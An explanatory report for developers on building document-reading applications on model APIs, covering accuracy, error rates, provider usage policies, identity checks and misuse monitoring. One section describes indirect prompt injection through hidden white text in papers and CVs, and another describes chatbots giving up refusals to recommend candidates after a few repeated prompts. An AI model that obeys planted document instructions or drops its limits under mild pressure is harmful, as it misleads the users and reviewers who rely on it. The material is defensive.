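Claude Opus 5.5 scored about seven points lower when it relied on a search than when it received the right pages. It lost another 18 points even with the right pages, so misreading and faulty reasoning were the larger problem. Tables caused many of the errors, and accuracy on table questions rose by 13 to 14 points when Sourati and colleagues added human transcriptions of the tables. The results also support sending the whole lease to a strong model, which did better that way than with a search. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with the whole lease, so a developer who switches to a cheaper model may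 also have to change how the application supplies the document.

Current models still get many of these questions wrong, even when they are given the evidence. The questions concern charts, tables and page layouts in reports, manuals and government documents, so the results do not show whether the legal tools have improved.

Professional work can be harder still. *GDP.pdf* (2026) gives models 100 tasks based on documents from fields such as insurance, construction and real estate. A model passes a task only if its answer meets all the graders' criteria. The best model in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 30.7%, according to *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026). The score is low partly because the test includes only tasks that at least two leading models had already failed, so it doesn't imply that a lease explainer would get two out of three answers wrong.

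For the lease explainer, the kinds of failure are more informative than the score. They include ignoring footnotes and exclusions, and relying on a passage that a later one replaces. Long documents with amendments were among the hardest. Leases often have all of these features. For example, the main text may set a rent, a schedule may make an exception, and a letter at the back may change both.

Applications can also fail on long documents because of the file format they send. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* found that when the application sent unprocessed PDFs to Anthropic's Sonnet model, accuracy fell from 57% on documents of 50 to 75 pages to 15% on those of 125 to 150. Much of the fall came from requests that never completed, but accuracy on completed requests also fell, from 62% to 47%. When the application sent page images or extracted text instead, accuracy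 barely changed with length. Sending an unprocessed PDF therefore suits a twenty-page flat lease, but the study advises against it above about 80 pages, which some commercial leases exceed.

Sometimes the right answer to a question about a document is that the document doesn't contain the answer. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test on documents of up to 2,303 pages, 218 of the 1,519 questions are of this kind. A developer's own test set can easily lack them, because people tend to write questions from what is on the page. If a tenant asks about keeping a dog and the lease doesn't mention pets, an application that answers "pets are not allowed" has invented a clause, and the tenant may get rid of the dog because of it.

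### Instructions hidden in a document

An application can fail even when its developer and user are both honest, because a document it processes may contain instructions written by someone who is not. The developer's instructions and the document both reach the model as text, so the model cannot reliably tell which instructions it should follow and may obey those in the document. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

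In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding such sentences in 17 research papers by authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. The authors had used white text or tiny type to tell any AI system reviewing the paper to be favourable. A human reviewer would have seen nothing unusual, but software that extracts text from a PDF copies white words along with black ones. A job applicant could try the same trick on the CV ranker.

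The developer can tell the model to treat everything in the document as material to analyse, and can mark clearly where the document starts and ends. Both steps help, but neither is reliable, because each just adds more text for the model to interpret. A better defence against invisible text is to run OCR on the page image and compare the result with the text in the file. A person should check any words that appear only in the file. This comparison won't catch an instruction in ordinary type on page 14 of a lease, where few people will read it.

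The most dependable protection is to limit what a deceived model can do. The invoice reader only needs to return a dozen fields, so it should not be able to send email, open other files or make payments. If an invoice contains new bank details, the clerk should confirm them by phoning the supplier on a number already in the ledger. This was good practice long before AI, and it works whether the fraudster is trying to fool the model or the clerk.

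The CV ranker is harder to protect this way, because its output is a judgement and a cheating applicant only wants to move a little way up the list. The developer can reduce the risk by using one request to extract facts from each CV and a second to rank applicants on those facts alone. A hidden command could then reach the second request only as an entry under "qualifications" or "employment", where a recruiter might notice it.

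### A different model under the same name

An application can also start to fail even when nobody has changed its code. Developers often request a model by a general name, which the provider may later reassign to a newer version. The newer version may be better on average but still write dates differently or refuse a question that the old one answered.

With open-weight models, the host matters too. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied traffic and measurements from the service AI Ping for the last quarter of 2025 in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3/R1. Their listed prices were often close to the official ones, but their speed, maximum input length and error handling varied much more. Some hosts reported failures with the wrong status code or an empty message, so a customer's program could mistake a failed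 request for a successful one.

The maximum length is a particular danger for the lease explainer. If a host cuts off text beyond its limit, the model may answer without the schedules at the back of the lease. A router that picks the cheapest or fastest host for each request makes this harder to predict, because two tenants with the same lease could get answers from different hosts. But Li and colleagues calculated that choosing between hosts would have cut the cost of one model by 37.8% compared with buying directly from its maker.

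They did not measure whether the hosts' answers were equally good. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) came closer by comparing samples of output from commercial hosts with output from the weights Meta published for its Llama models. At 11 of 31 services, the output differed by more than chance would explain. That doesn't prove the answers were worse, since hosts sometimes store a model's numbers less precisely to save money, which may do little harm. But a developer who tested the model on one host cannot assume the results hold on another.

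### How small errors add up

Vendors usually quote accuracy per field, while an accounts department cares about whole invoices. If each field is correct with probability *a*, and errors are independent, the chance that a document with *n* fields has at least one mistake is

chance of a mistake = 1 − aⁿ

If each field is 99% accurate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 fields is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Roughly 9,100 of the 50,000 one-page invoices in the earlier example would contain an error.

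| Accuracy per field | 5 fields | 20 fields | 100 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

Real errors cluster in certain documents rather than occurring independently. A crumpled receipt may produce five mistakes and a clean PDF none. If 1% of all field values are wrong and each document has 20 fields, the share of documents with a mistake could be anywhere from 1%, if every field in the affected documents is wrong, to 20%, if no document has more than one error. The 18% figure is therefore close to the worst case. Clustered errors are also easier to deal with, because the developer can send every poor photograph to a person.

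The table suggests that extracting fewer fields is an easy way to reduce errors. Developers are tempted to ask for everything on the page because the extra output costs almost nothing. If a company extracts only the five values it needs to pay a bill, the share of records with a mistake falls from 18% to about 5% at the same accuracy per field.

The same arithmetic applies to the CV ranker. If 300 people apply for a job and the software extracts 20 facts from each CV with 99% accuracy, it will get at least one fact wrong for about 55 of them. Many of those mistakes will make no difference, but because the tool ranks applicants, an error that moves one person up also moves others down, and one of them may lose an interview as a result.

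### Who would notice?

The model provider could in principle compare an invoice with the model's output while it keeps its logs, but it does not learn whether the clerk corrected the total. It therefore cannot tell whether someone caught a wrong answer or acted on it.

The developer is better placed to notice errors, if it keeps records. Each time a clerk changes a value in the invoice reader, the application can save the old value, the new one and the page, which gives the developer a growing list of real errors for almost no extra work. A developer that deletes everything immediately to protect users' privacy loses this list, and one that sells the application to run on customers' own systems may never have it.

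The deployer sees finished output, which usually looks plausible, and later learns about only one kind of mistake. If the CV ranker puts a weak candidate near the top, the recruiter finds out at the interview, but nobody interviews a strong candidate ranked near the bottom, so the employer never discovers that mistake. A recruiter could use the tool for years, find most of the shortlisted people suitable, and reasonably conclude that it works well.

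The applicant sees the rejection but not what the software extracted about her. If someone showed her, she could spot in seconds that it had missed her degree.

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the limit of what an organisation can see along its supply chain the "accountability horizon". An employer knows which company sold it the CV ranker but may not know whose model the tool uses, let alone which host runs it. *Position is Power* describes the limit as structural as well as technical, so better tools for inspecting a model would not remove it. Outsiders also have an incomplete view. Cen and colleagues mapped the industry from more than 13,000 public documents and warn that private deals do not appear in them.

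Some faults arise only from the way parts are combined. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that such a risk may not appear until someone uses the finished system, and that companies probably keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons.

Hiring tools are the best-documented example. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed research and regulations on these tools in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. They explain that software for reading CVs can show no bias when tested alone, yet contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking method and cut-off. For example, the software might record part-time work as a gap, the ranking method might mark down applicants with gaps, and the employer might reject the bottom half of the list. People who worked part-time while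 raising children would then be more likely to be rejected, even though each part worked as its maker intended.

Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a mismatch between who understands hiring tools and who controls them. Vendors design the algorithms but see little of how employers use them. Employers choose and configure the tools, and often carry the legal responsibility, but cannot inspect them. Applicants can complain, but lack the scores and criteria they need to make a good case. Auditors have limited access to the systems and the training data. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of some hiring tools, but research cited in the review found that only 5% of employers had posted one. Published audits also go out of date quickly, because vendors keep updating the software and employers keep adjusting the cut-offs.

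The review contains no new measurements, and one of its claims is too strong. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if all the companies cooperated, no single one could see enough to audit the whole system. But an employer can test the whole system from the outside without understanding its parts. It can submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in a name, an employment gap or a page layout, and compare their ranks. If the ranks differ, the employer won't know which company caused the difference, but it can stop using the tool until the vendors explain it. Sharma and Molamohammadi themselves recommend audits of complete systems.

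Public incident databases record some failures that the companies miss. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts reports from anyone and relies heavily on news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning the news. Except where a law forces a company to report, both depend on someone noticing a failure, blaming an AI system and making it public. Lawyers' filings with invented cases are well covered because judges write about them in public decisions, but a tenant who wrongly gives up a deposit leaves no such public record. Developers can therefore find good examples for their test sets in the databases, which don't reliably show how often applications fail.

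### What it took to find errors about elections

Finding this kind of error can take a lot of work. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of chatbots before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner's non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the study from a consultancy. The researchers put common search questions to seven AI services and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers to voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

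A voter who asks once can't see this pattern. She gets one confident answer, and if it gives a registration deadline later than the real one, she finds out when it is too late to register. The researchers found the errors only because they asked thousands of questions and compared the answers with the official rules.

Katie McQue covered the findings for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The companies' replies are especially relevant to application developers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their work through an API. The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on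 the web and found them comparable. The comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement.

Either way, Anthropic's remark matters to anyone building on a model API, because a provider's own chatbot comes with instructions and safeguards that API customers may not get. Anthropic also said that it had recently improved how Claude handles requests for voting advice by changing the default instructions on its website. That change does not automatically reach a lease explainer that runs on the same model. Developers who try out questions in the chatbot have therefore not tested how their own application will answer them.

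In NPR's own test, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but four produced lists after two or three prompts. Telling them that the user was "in a hurry" was often enough. A lease explainer instructed to decline questions about immigration law could just as easily answer one when a worried tenant asks twice.

### Checks that one developer can afford

Rerunning the test set after every change is the most useful check, and with GPT-6.2 Sol a run of 300 one-page invoices costs only about $1.80. The developer should look at which invoices' results changed as well as the overall score, because a new version that fixes six invoices and breaks six others has the same error rate but creates a new problem for six suppliers. Running the set several times also helps, because a model can answer the same question differently on different days. *GDP.pdf* runs each task five times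 and averages the results.

Doulcet and colleagues tried using a second model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to do the marking. They showed it a page and two attempts to transcribe it. The model usually picked a correct version over a faulty one. When both were faulty, it picked the one with the more serious error 29% of the time. A model can therefore help find answers that need attention, but the developer should have a person decide what counts as correct in the test set. For invoices, ordinary code can then do the marking.

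A test set goes out of date as new suppliers and new kinds of document arrive, so someone also has to review a random sample of live output. If 1% of records are wrong, a reviewer needs to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At two minutes each and $30 an hour, that is ten hours' work and $300, which a small business could spread over a month or two. If errors are ten times rarer, the sample has to be ten times larger. This makes sampling good at revealing common problems but nearly useless for rare, expensive ones, so someone should check every large payment.

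The developer should also request a specific, dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and fix the host when using a router. This practice, called pinning, lets the developer decide when to change the model, after a test run, and makes failures easier to trace. Providers eventually retire old versions, so pinning only postpones the change. The host may also alter its hardware or software without changing the version name, so it is worth running part of the test set every week.

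Finally, people need a way to report wrong output. In the invoice reader, a button beside each field is enough. In the lease explainer, the button should save the question, the answer and the model version, and the developer should ask the tenant for permission to keep the lease to investigate. Without that record, the developer may not be able to reproduce the mistake. A tenant who doesn't know an answer is wrong won't press the button, so the developer should also pay a housing adviser to read a few dozen answers every month.

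Only the recruiter sees a complaint button inside the CV ranker. The employer could instead email each applicant the facts the software extracted, such as degrees, dates and job titles, and allow a few days for corrections before ranking anyone. This would add little to the cost of the software, and applicants, unlike the recruiter, can easily tell when a degree is missing.

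## Who may build on a model API, and what must they agree to?

For most models, a developer can open an account, accept the provider's terms and release an application the same day, without the provider reviewing it first. In February 2021, when the changelog of its usage policies begins, OpenAI still decided which of its customers' applications could go live. It has since stopped reviewing ordinary applications and started checking some of its customers instead.

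### How OpenAI stopped reviewing applications

The early rules were very specific. On 26 February 2021, OpenAI clarified that developers could not build tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts. Two weeks later it added detailed requirements that applied case by case, and by November its guidelines listed uses it would almost always approve and uses it did not allow.

By reviewing each application, OpenAI learned what people were building and could ask about things that never appear in an API request. A reviewer could have asked the CV ranker's developer whether a recruiter would read the low-ranked CVs. But review delayed every developer, honest or not, and the workload grew with the number of applications. Approval also covered only the application the developer had described, and a developer can change an application in a minute by rewriting its system prompt.

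OpenAI dropped its waiting list for API access at about the time it added content guidelines in November 2021. It said it expected to keep streamlining the process for developers as its safeguards improved. On 25 October 2022, it began letting developers launch their applications as soon as they had submitted them for review, provided they followed the rules. OpenAI still had a list of submitted applications, but it could no longer stop a bad one before anyone used it. Fifteen days later it ended registration as well and stopped keeping that list.

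A developer posting in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quoted the company as saying it believed a mix of automated and manual monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse" and would reduce friction for developers. That is plausible for a spammer, who can describe the application as a newsletter tool on a form but has to put the spam itself through the API. It is much less convincing for the CV ranker, because its developer would have filled in the form honestly and its requests look harmless.

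OpenAI's written rules became more specific after it stopped checking applications against them. In February 2023, three months after registration ended, it added guidance on industries it considered high-risk.

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify their identity with a government-issued ID before using some of its models. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, the company said the check was a response to "a small minority of developers" who deliberately broke its rules. At first, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. Depending on the product, OpenAI may also ask for business records, such as a registration number and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for the company.

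These checks let OpenAI connect an account to a real person, but they do not show what that person is building. Someone OpenAI has banned needs another person's passport to get verified again.

### Approval for companies that resell access

Under the newest requirement, in force since 20 November 2026, intermediaries need OpenAI's prior approval. Intermediaries weaken a system that relies on monitoring and bans, because thousands of people can reach OpenAI's models through a company that OpenAI knows only as one customer. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), an approved intermediary must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with what it finds and align its enforcement with that of other services.

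Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site whose title means roughly "OpenAI offers Justin Sun an amnesty", explains that under the last duty, someone banned by one intermediary should not be able to sign up with the next. Sun, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, founded the reseller b.ai, where customers can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. It has more than two million users and handled 18.69 billion tokens on its busiest day, enough for about 300,000 questions to the lease explainer. A reseller that does not know who its customers are cannot investigate them or help enforce a ban. Huxiu therefore expects b.ai either to change its business drastically or to stop offering OpenAI's models.

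Developers who buy from resellers might benefit from the rule too. Huxiu cites an audit in which resellers' versions of models scored up to 47% below the official ones. The models also failed 46% of the audit's fingerprint tests, which try to identify a model from its output. A developer who saves money by using a reseller may be building on a different model from the one advertised.

Huxiu explains the rule mostly in commercial terms. Some resellers use pools of cheap accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price, which costs OpenAI revenue. In Huxiu's view, OpenAI wants to control the resellers rather than eliminate them, because they reach customers it cannot easily serve and can help it spot people copying its models. The approval process may also protect established routers such as OpenRouter from new competitors. This is one writer's interpretation, and the duties make sense on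 safety grounds alone. But the policy sets no criteria or deadline for approval, so a new router has to build its business without knowing whether OpenAI will allow it.

The exemption for applications that use a model only to power their own features clearly covers the lease explainer, but a general chat application that forwards whatever its users type is harder to classify. An application that asks each user to supply their own OpenAI key is also harder to classify. A developer raised that case in the 2022 forum thread, and another member replied that they were still unsure of the answer. The 2026 policy does not mention user-supplied keys.

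### Location, ownership and special access

Anthropic restricts customers by location and, since September 2025, by ownership. It restated both rules in the usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, and called the update a clarification of its existing policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that a business may not use Claude if it is headquartered or legally registered in a region Anthropic does not support, or if people or organisations in such a region control it or own most of it. Without the ownership test, a company could get round the location rule by opening a subsidiary in a supported region.

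The test can exclude a developer for reasons unrelated to the application. A two-person firm in London is not allowed to build the lease explainer on Claude if its majority owner is in an unsupported region, even if all its users are British tenants. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also forbids developers from giving end users access that breaches the regional rules, so the CV ranker's developer has to consider who owns the employers that buy it. A public register may show majority ownership, but control can depend on a private agreement that a small developer has no way of finding.

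The providers have brought back applications for approval in some dangerous fields. Claude's safeguards can block legitimate security or biology work as well as harmful work, so Anthropic lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives separately approved customers models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber for work like authorised penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission.

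Special access gives thieves a good reason to steal a customer's account. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to log in with a hardware passkey, a small physical device, to use its most advanced cyber models. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that API customers cannot fully automate their software if a person has to use the device to authorise access, but that an attacker can steal an open session if the device is not required for every request. Forrester adds that the devices are unavailable in some countries and awkward for people with limited dexterity or sight, and suggests that passkeys stored in software might be a better compromise.

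These programmes examine the customer and the purpose, much as OpenAI's reviewers did in 2021, but for far fewer people. In the Semafor opinion piece *To get AI right, it should be a right*, OpenAI also defends the general idea of open access with limits. It compares AI to electricity and clean water and proposes a "Right to AI" that would cover useful free tools, but not unmediated access to the most advanced systems.

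### What counts as high-risk

None of these checks would catch a carelessly built CV-ranking tool. The rules that apply to it are in the usage policies' sections on important decisions, and Anthropic's rules are the more detailed.

Anthropic lists eleven high-risk areas, including legal advice, housing and employment. If Claude produces a recommendation about someone in one of these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it before anyone gives it to an individual as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the output, plus a licence where the law requires one, and remains responsible for the result. The individual must also be told clearly that AI was involved, but need not be told which model.

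Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said that the previous version's high-risk requirements applied only when a model's output was consumer-facing, not to dealings between businesses. This left a large gap. The lease explainer was covered because its answers go to a tenant, but a CV ranker sold to employers could be exempt because its output goes to a recruiter, even though the applicant has more at stake. The 2026 policy has no such limit and explicitly names the screening and ranking of job candidates.

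OpenAI's rules are shorter and leave more to the developer's judgement. The 2025 version prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The 2026 version refers instead to "high-stakes actions", which include decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or other important interests. It does not specify who should do the review or how thorough it must be, or require the developer to tell the person affected.

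OpenAI also changed its rule on professional advice. Its 2025 policy banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. The 2026 wording bans building or offering AI tools that provide such advice to others, which makes it clearer that the rule is aimed at developers. Developers also may not suggest that the AI has professional credentials.

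Google took a similar approach to OpenAI when it revised its prohibited-use policy in December 2024. It allowed automated decisions that seriously affected people's rights in fields such as employment and housing, provided a human supervised them.

### The three applications under both policies

The table gives a plain reading of the OpenAI and Anthropic policies for two versions of each sample application.

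| Application | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader that fills in fields | No special conditions | No special conditions |
| Invoice reader that also pays suppliers | Human review if a payment materially affects a person | Normally outside the high-risk rules |
| Lease explainer that finds and quotes clauses | Probably no special conditions | Must tell users it is AI |
| Lease explainer that says whether the tenant can get her deposit back | A licensed professional, if the advice legally requires one | Qualified review of each answer, and disclosure |
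| CV tool that summarises applications | Human review if the summaries lead to automatic rejections | Outside the high-risk rules if a recruiter makes the judgement |
| CV tool that ranks applicants | Human review | Qualified review, and disclosure to applicants |

The invoice reader is an easy case because Anthropic exempts business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual. OpenAI's new wording could apply if the application automatically pays a self-employed supplier who depends on the money. Having a clerk approve each payment, a sensible precaution in any case, would satisfy the rule.

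Whether the lease explainer is exempt can depend on how it phrases its answers. Anthropic exempts general information, such as what a law says, as long as the application does not relate it to the individual's circumstances. But the tenant uploaded her own lease because she wants to know what it means for her. "Clause 12 deals with deductions from the deposit" is probably exempt, but "Your landlord can't deduct the cleaning bill" is advice about her legal rights.

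Anthropic requires a qualified person to review that second answer before the tenant gets it. Paying a housing adviser to read a few dozen answers a month would help the developer find mistakes but would not meet this requirement. If an adviser costs $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each answer, each review costs $5, nearly forty times the 13 cents for answering the question with GPT-6.1 Sol, and the tenant has to wait for it. A developer who follows the rule can either turn the explainer into an advice service with paid staff or restrict it to finding clauses and explaining them in general terms.

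Under OpenAI's policy, the answer depends on local law, which the developer has to check. If only a lawyer may give a tenant this kind of advice, the developer needs a lawyer's "appropriate involvement", which might not require the lawyer to approve every answer. The clause on licensed advice does not apply where anyone may give such advice. The same application could therefore be acceptable in one country and prohibited in another.

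The strict rule also has a drawback for tenants. Many people who would use a free lease explainer cannot afford a lawyer, so without it they may get no advice at all. But tenants without a lawyer are also the least likely to notice a wrong answer. Anthropic's exemption for general information is a reasonable compromise, although a tenant who reads that "clause 12 allows deductions for cleaning" may take this as the answer to her question and not ask whether the clause is valid.

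Both policies require human review of the CV ranker's output, but it isn't obvious what that involves. Suppose 300 people apply and the recruiter reads the top ten CVs, invites five people to interview and rejects everyone else. The recruiter has looked at the tool's recommendation and could have changed it, but 290 applicants were rejected on the software's ranking alone. Reading all 300 CVs at two minutes each would take ten hours, which is the work the employer bought the tool to avoid. The word "meaningfully" in Anthropic's policy suggests that reading only the top ten is not enough, but the policy doesn't state this explicitly.

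Developers can also design their products to avoid the high-risk rules. Anthropic exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation, as well as fixed formulas where the model makes no judgement about the individual. A developer could have Claude extract degrees and years of experience from each CV, then use ordinary code to award points and sort the list. The developer could reasonably argue that this version needs neither review nor disclosure. In some ways it is better, because the employer can check how points are awarded, which they could not do if Claude scored the CVs. But if Claude misses a degree, the applicant could still lose points and miss out on an interview.

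OpenAI also bans evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, a rule that a hiring tool could break. Scoring qualifications against a job description is probably acceptable, but an employer who asks the ranker to judge from a cover letter whether someone is "resilient" or "a good cultural fit" comes much closer to prohibited profiling.

### How providers check these promises

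Usually, a developer agrees to the provider's rules and the provider monitors use of the API. OpenAI's *Business Terms* allow customers to put its models into their own products and offer them to end users, and make the usage policies part of the contract. Anthropic has a team that monitors for violations, and can warn customers, slow their access or close their accounts. OpenAI can block an individual user's safety identifier, and its *Safety checks* states that a whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

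Anthropic requires that a recruiter review the ranking and that the employer tell applicants about the AI, but it cannot tell from the CV ranker's requests whether either happened. Its contract is with the developer, while the recruiter works for the employer. The developer has to include the requirements in its own contract with each employer and rely on the employer to follow them.

To find out more, a provider that sees an account ranking job applicants could ask the developer for the name of the person responsible, a description of the review and a copy of the notice to applicants. It could then request the review records for a few cases. This would restore a little of the application review that OpenAI dropped in 2022, but only for accounts in high-risk areas. A dishonest developer could invent the answers, and a provider that cannot see a customer's requests would not know whom to ask.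 Asking would still help with honest developers who have never read the policy, who are probably the more common problem.

### Should small developers have to prove who they are?

The main argument for identity checks is that they make deliberate misuse harder. If opening an account takes only an email address, a banned abuser can return within minutes. Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe told IT Brew that OpenAI's check was a simple form of regulation that did not need a new system of records. He compared it with the "know your customer" rules that cryptocurrency businesses follow to prevent money laundering. An honest developer with a passport and a phone can complete the check with little effort. Developers who fail it keep the access they already had, so an invoice reader they had already built would keep working.

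In the same article, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step". She argued that companies also need to watch for unusual behaviour, because criminals can take over the account of someone who has already passed. The check covers the organisation that holds the account, not the people who use its application. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers make their users log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. That may be sensible for a tool that writes code, but asking for an ID card before explaining a lease would put off many of the tenants who need help most.

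Identity verification burdens some developers more than others. OpenAI accepts only physical documents from countries it supports, and rejects mobile driving licences and other digital IDs. Its staff cannot override a result or give details about a decision, and developers can appeal only if their particular verification process allows it. A large company can ask another employee to try, but a developer working alone whose passport photo doesn't match a selfie may not get a second attempt. That developer can still use older models, but this helps less once the provider starts to retire them.

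Identity checks are easiest to justify for models that could do serious damage if misused, such as those built for cyberattack and defence. They also make sense for intermediaries, since one careless intermediary can give thousands of people access. They have little benefit for an invoice reader built on a cheap general-purpose model. The mistakes that hurt suppliers, tenants and job applicants usually come from developers who would easily pass an identity check.

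## How do model providers detect misuse, and what do they miss?

Providers rely mostly on software to monitor what developers send through their accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic receive far too many requests for people to read, so both use classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a text is to break the rules. A classifier can detect a request for help making a toxin, but not the purpose behind it.

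### From a flagged request to a suspended account

OpenAI says that, under a procedure it introduced with GPT-5, software sorts requests by level of risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

OpenAI can also act against a single user of an application. Many applications show an answer word by word as the model generates it, but when OpenAI suspects a user, it can hold the answer back while it runs more checks. The user then sees a delayed answer or none. If OpenAI is confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks that user from its models.

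OpenAI currently uses these individual blocks for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a separate procedure for its specialised security models. If suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily suspend access while it reviews the activity, and customers who want access back before seven days are up can contact support. OpenAI says it is still calibrating the system and will occasionally flag legitimate security work. Anthropic likewise tells customers that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

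These procedures focus on a few kinds of catastrophic harm. An employer who uses the CV ranker to score applicants' personalities may be breaking OpenAI's usage policy, but there is no indication in the procedures that a classifier checks for this.

### Why one user can cost everyone access

Suppose the lease explainer has 5,000 users, and one of them finds that it answers questions about other subjects and keeps asking about toxins. All 5,000 people reach OpenAI through the developer's account, so if the developer sends no safety identifiers, OpenAI can only tolerate the requests or cut off the whole application. For its security models, OpenAI states that it may suspend the entire organisation if the developer sends no identifiers, but that with identifiers it may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

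Safety identifiers therefore protect developers for relatively little effort, but OpenAI only recommends them. To use them, a developer has to recognise returning users, usually by making them log in, and attach the same code separately in each of OpenAI's APIs. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier. If it blocks a tenant by mistake, the developer could give her a new code, but OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from returning under new accounts.

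Seven days is a short time for a one-person business, because a developer on a two-week holiday could miss the warning and return to an application that no longer works. The warnings should go to an address that someone reads every day. Checking that each question is about a lease before sending it to the model also helps, because it keeps many off-topic requests from reaching OpenAI.

### Why most alarms are false

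Serious misuse is rare, so even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It catches 99 harmful requests. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, because 0.1% of 9,999,900 is almost exactly 10,000. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

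which here gives 99 ÷ 10,099, or just under 1%. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

Detecting every case of misuse would add only one more true alarm, so the provider gains much more by reducing false alarms. But a classifier that flags less usually misses more misuse too.

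If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of the 10,099 alarms, the work takes about 840 hours. If the 10 million requests arrive in one day, the provider needs about 105 full-time reviewers. They will read roughly a hundred innocent people's documents for each harmful request they find, and may get so used to dismissing false alarms that they dismiss a real one.

This is a good reason to wait for repeated flags before acting against an account. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 people who send 100 each, and the provider investigates only people with at least three flags. If false alarms happen at random, about 15 innocent people will reach three. But this method requires the provider to know which requests came from the same person, and it takes no action against someone who sends one harmful request and stops.

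False alarms depend on what an application reads, though. The invoice reader may never trigger one, while an application that reads chemical safety sheets for a warehouse could trigger them every day because the sheets are full of the names of poisons. Waiting for three flags does not protect that developer, who would be wise to run a few hundred typical documents through the API before launch and keep a short description of the product ready in case OpenAI sends a warning.

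There is little public evidence about how often providers penalize users by mistake. Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans, or roughly 3% of those appealed. This is not an error rate, because most banned users did not appeal and Anthropic judged the appeals itself. The figures also do not separate API developers from chatbot users.

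### What providers keep

To find a pattern across requests, the provider has to store them or at least some record of them. The table combines OpenAI's rules with those in Anthropic's *API and data retention* and its privacy documents.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard monitoring | Keeps logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days for its most capable models |
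| Content that a classifier flags | May keep it longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | May keep it for up to 2 years, and the classifier's scores for up to 7 |
| Zero data retention | Keeps no prompts or answers, except images that may show child sexual abuse | Keeps classifier results, and may keep flagged content for up to 2 years |

Zero data retention therefore has exceptions. After giving written notice, OpenAI may also withdraw it from particular customers for particular models, and may store and review flagged content if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

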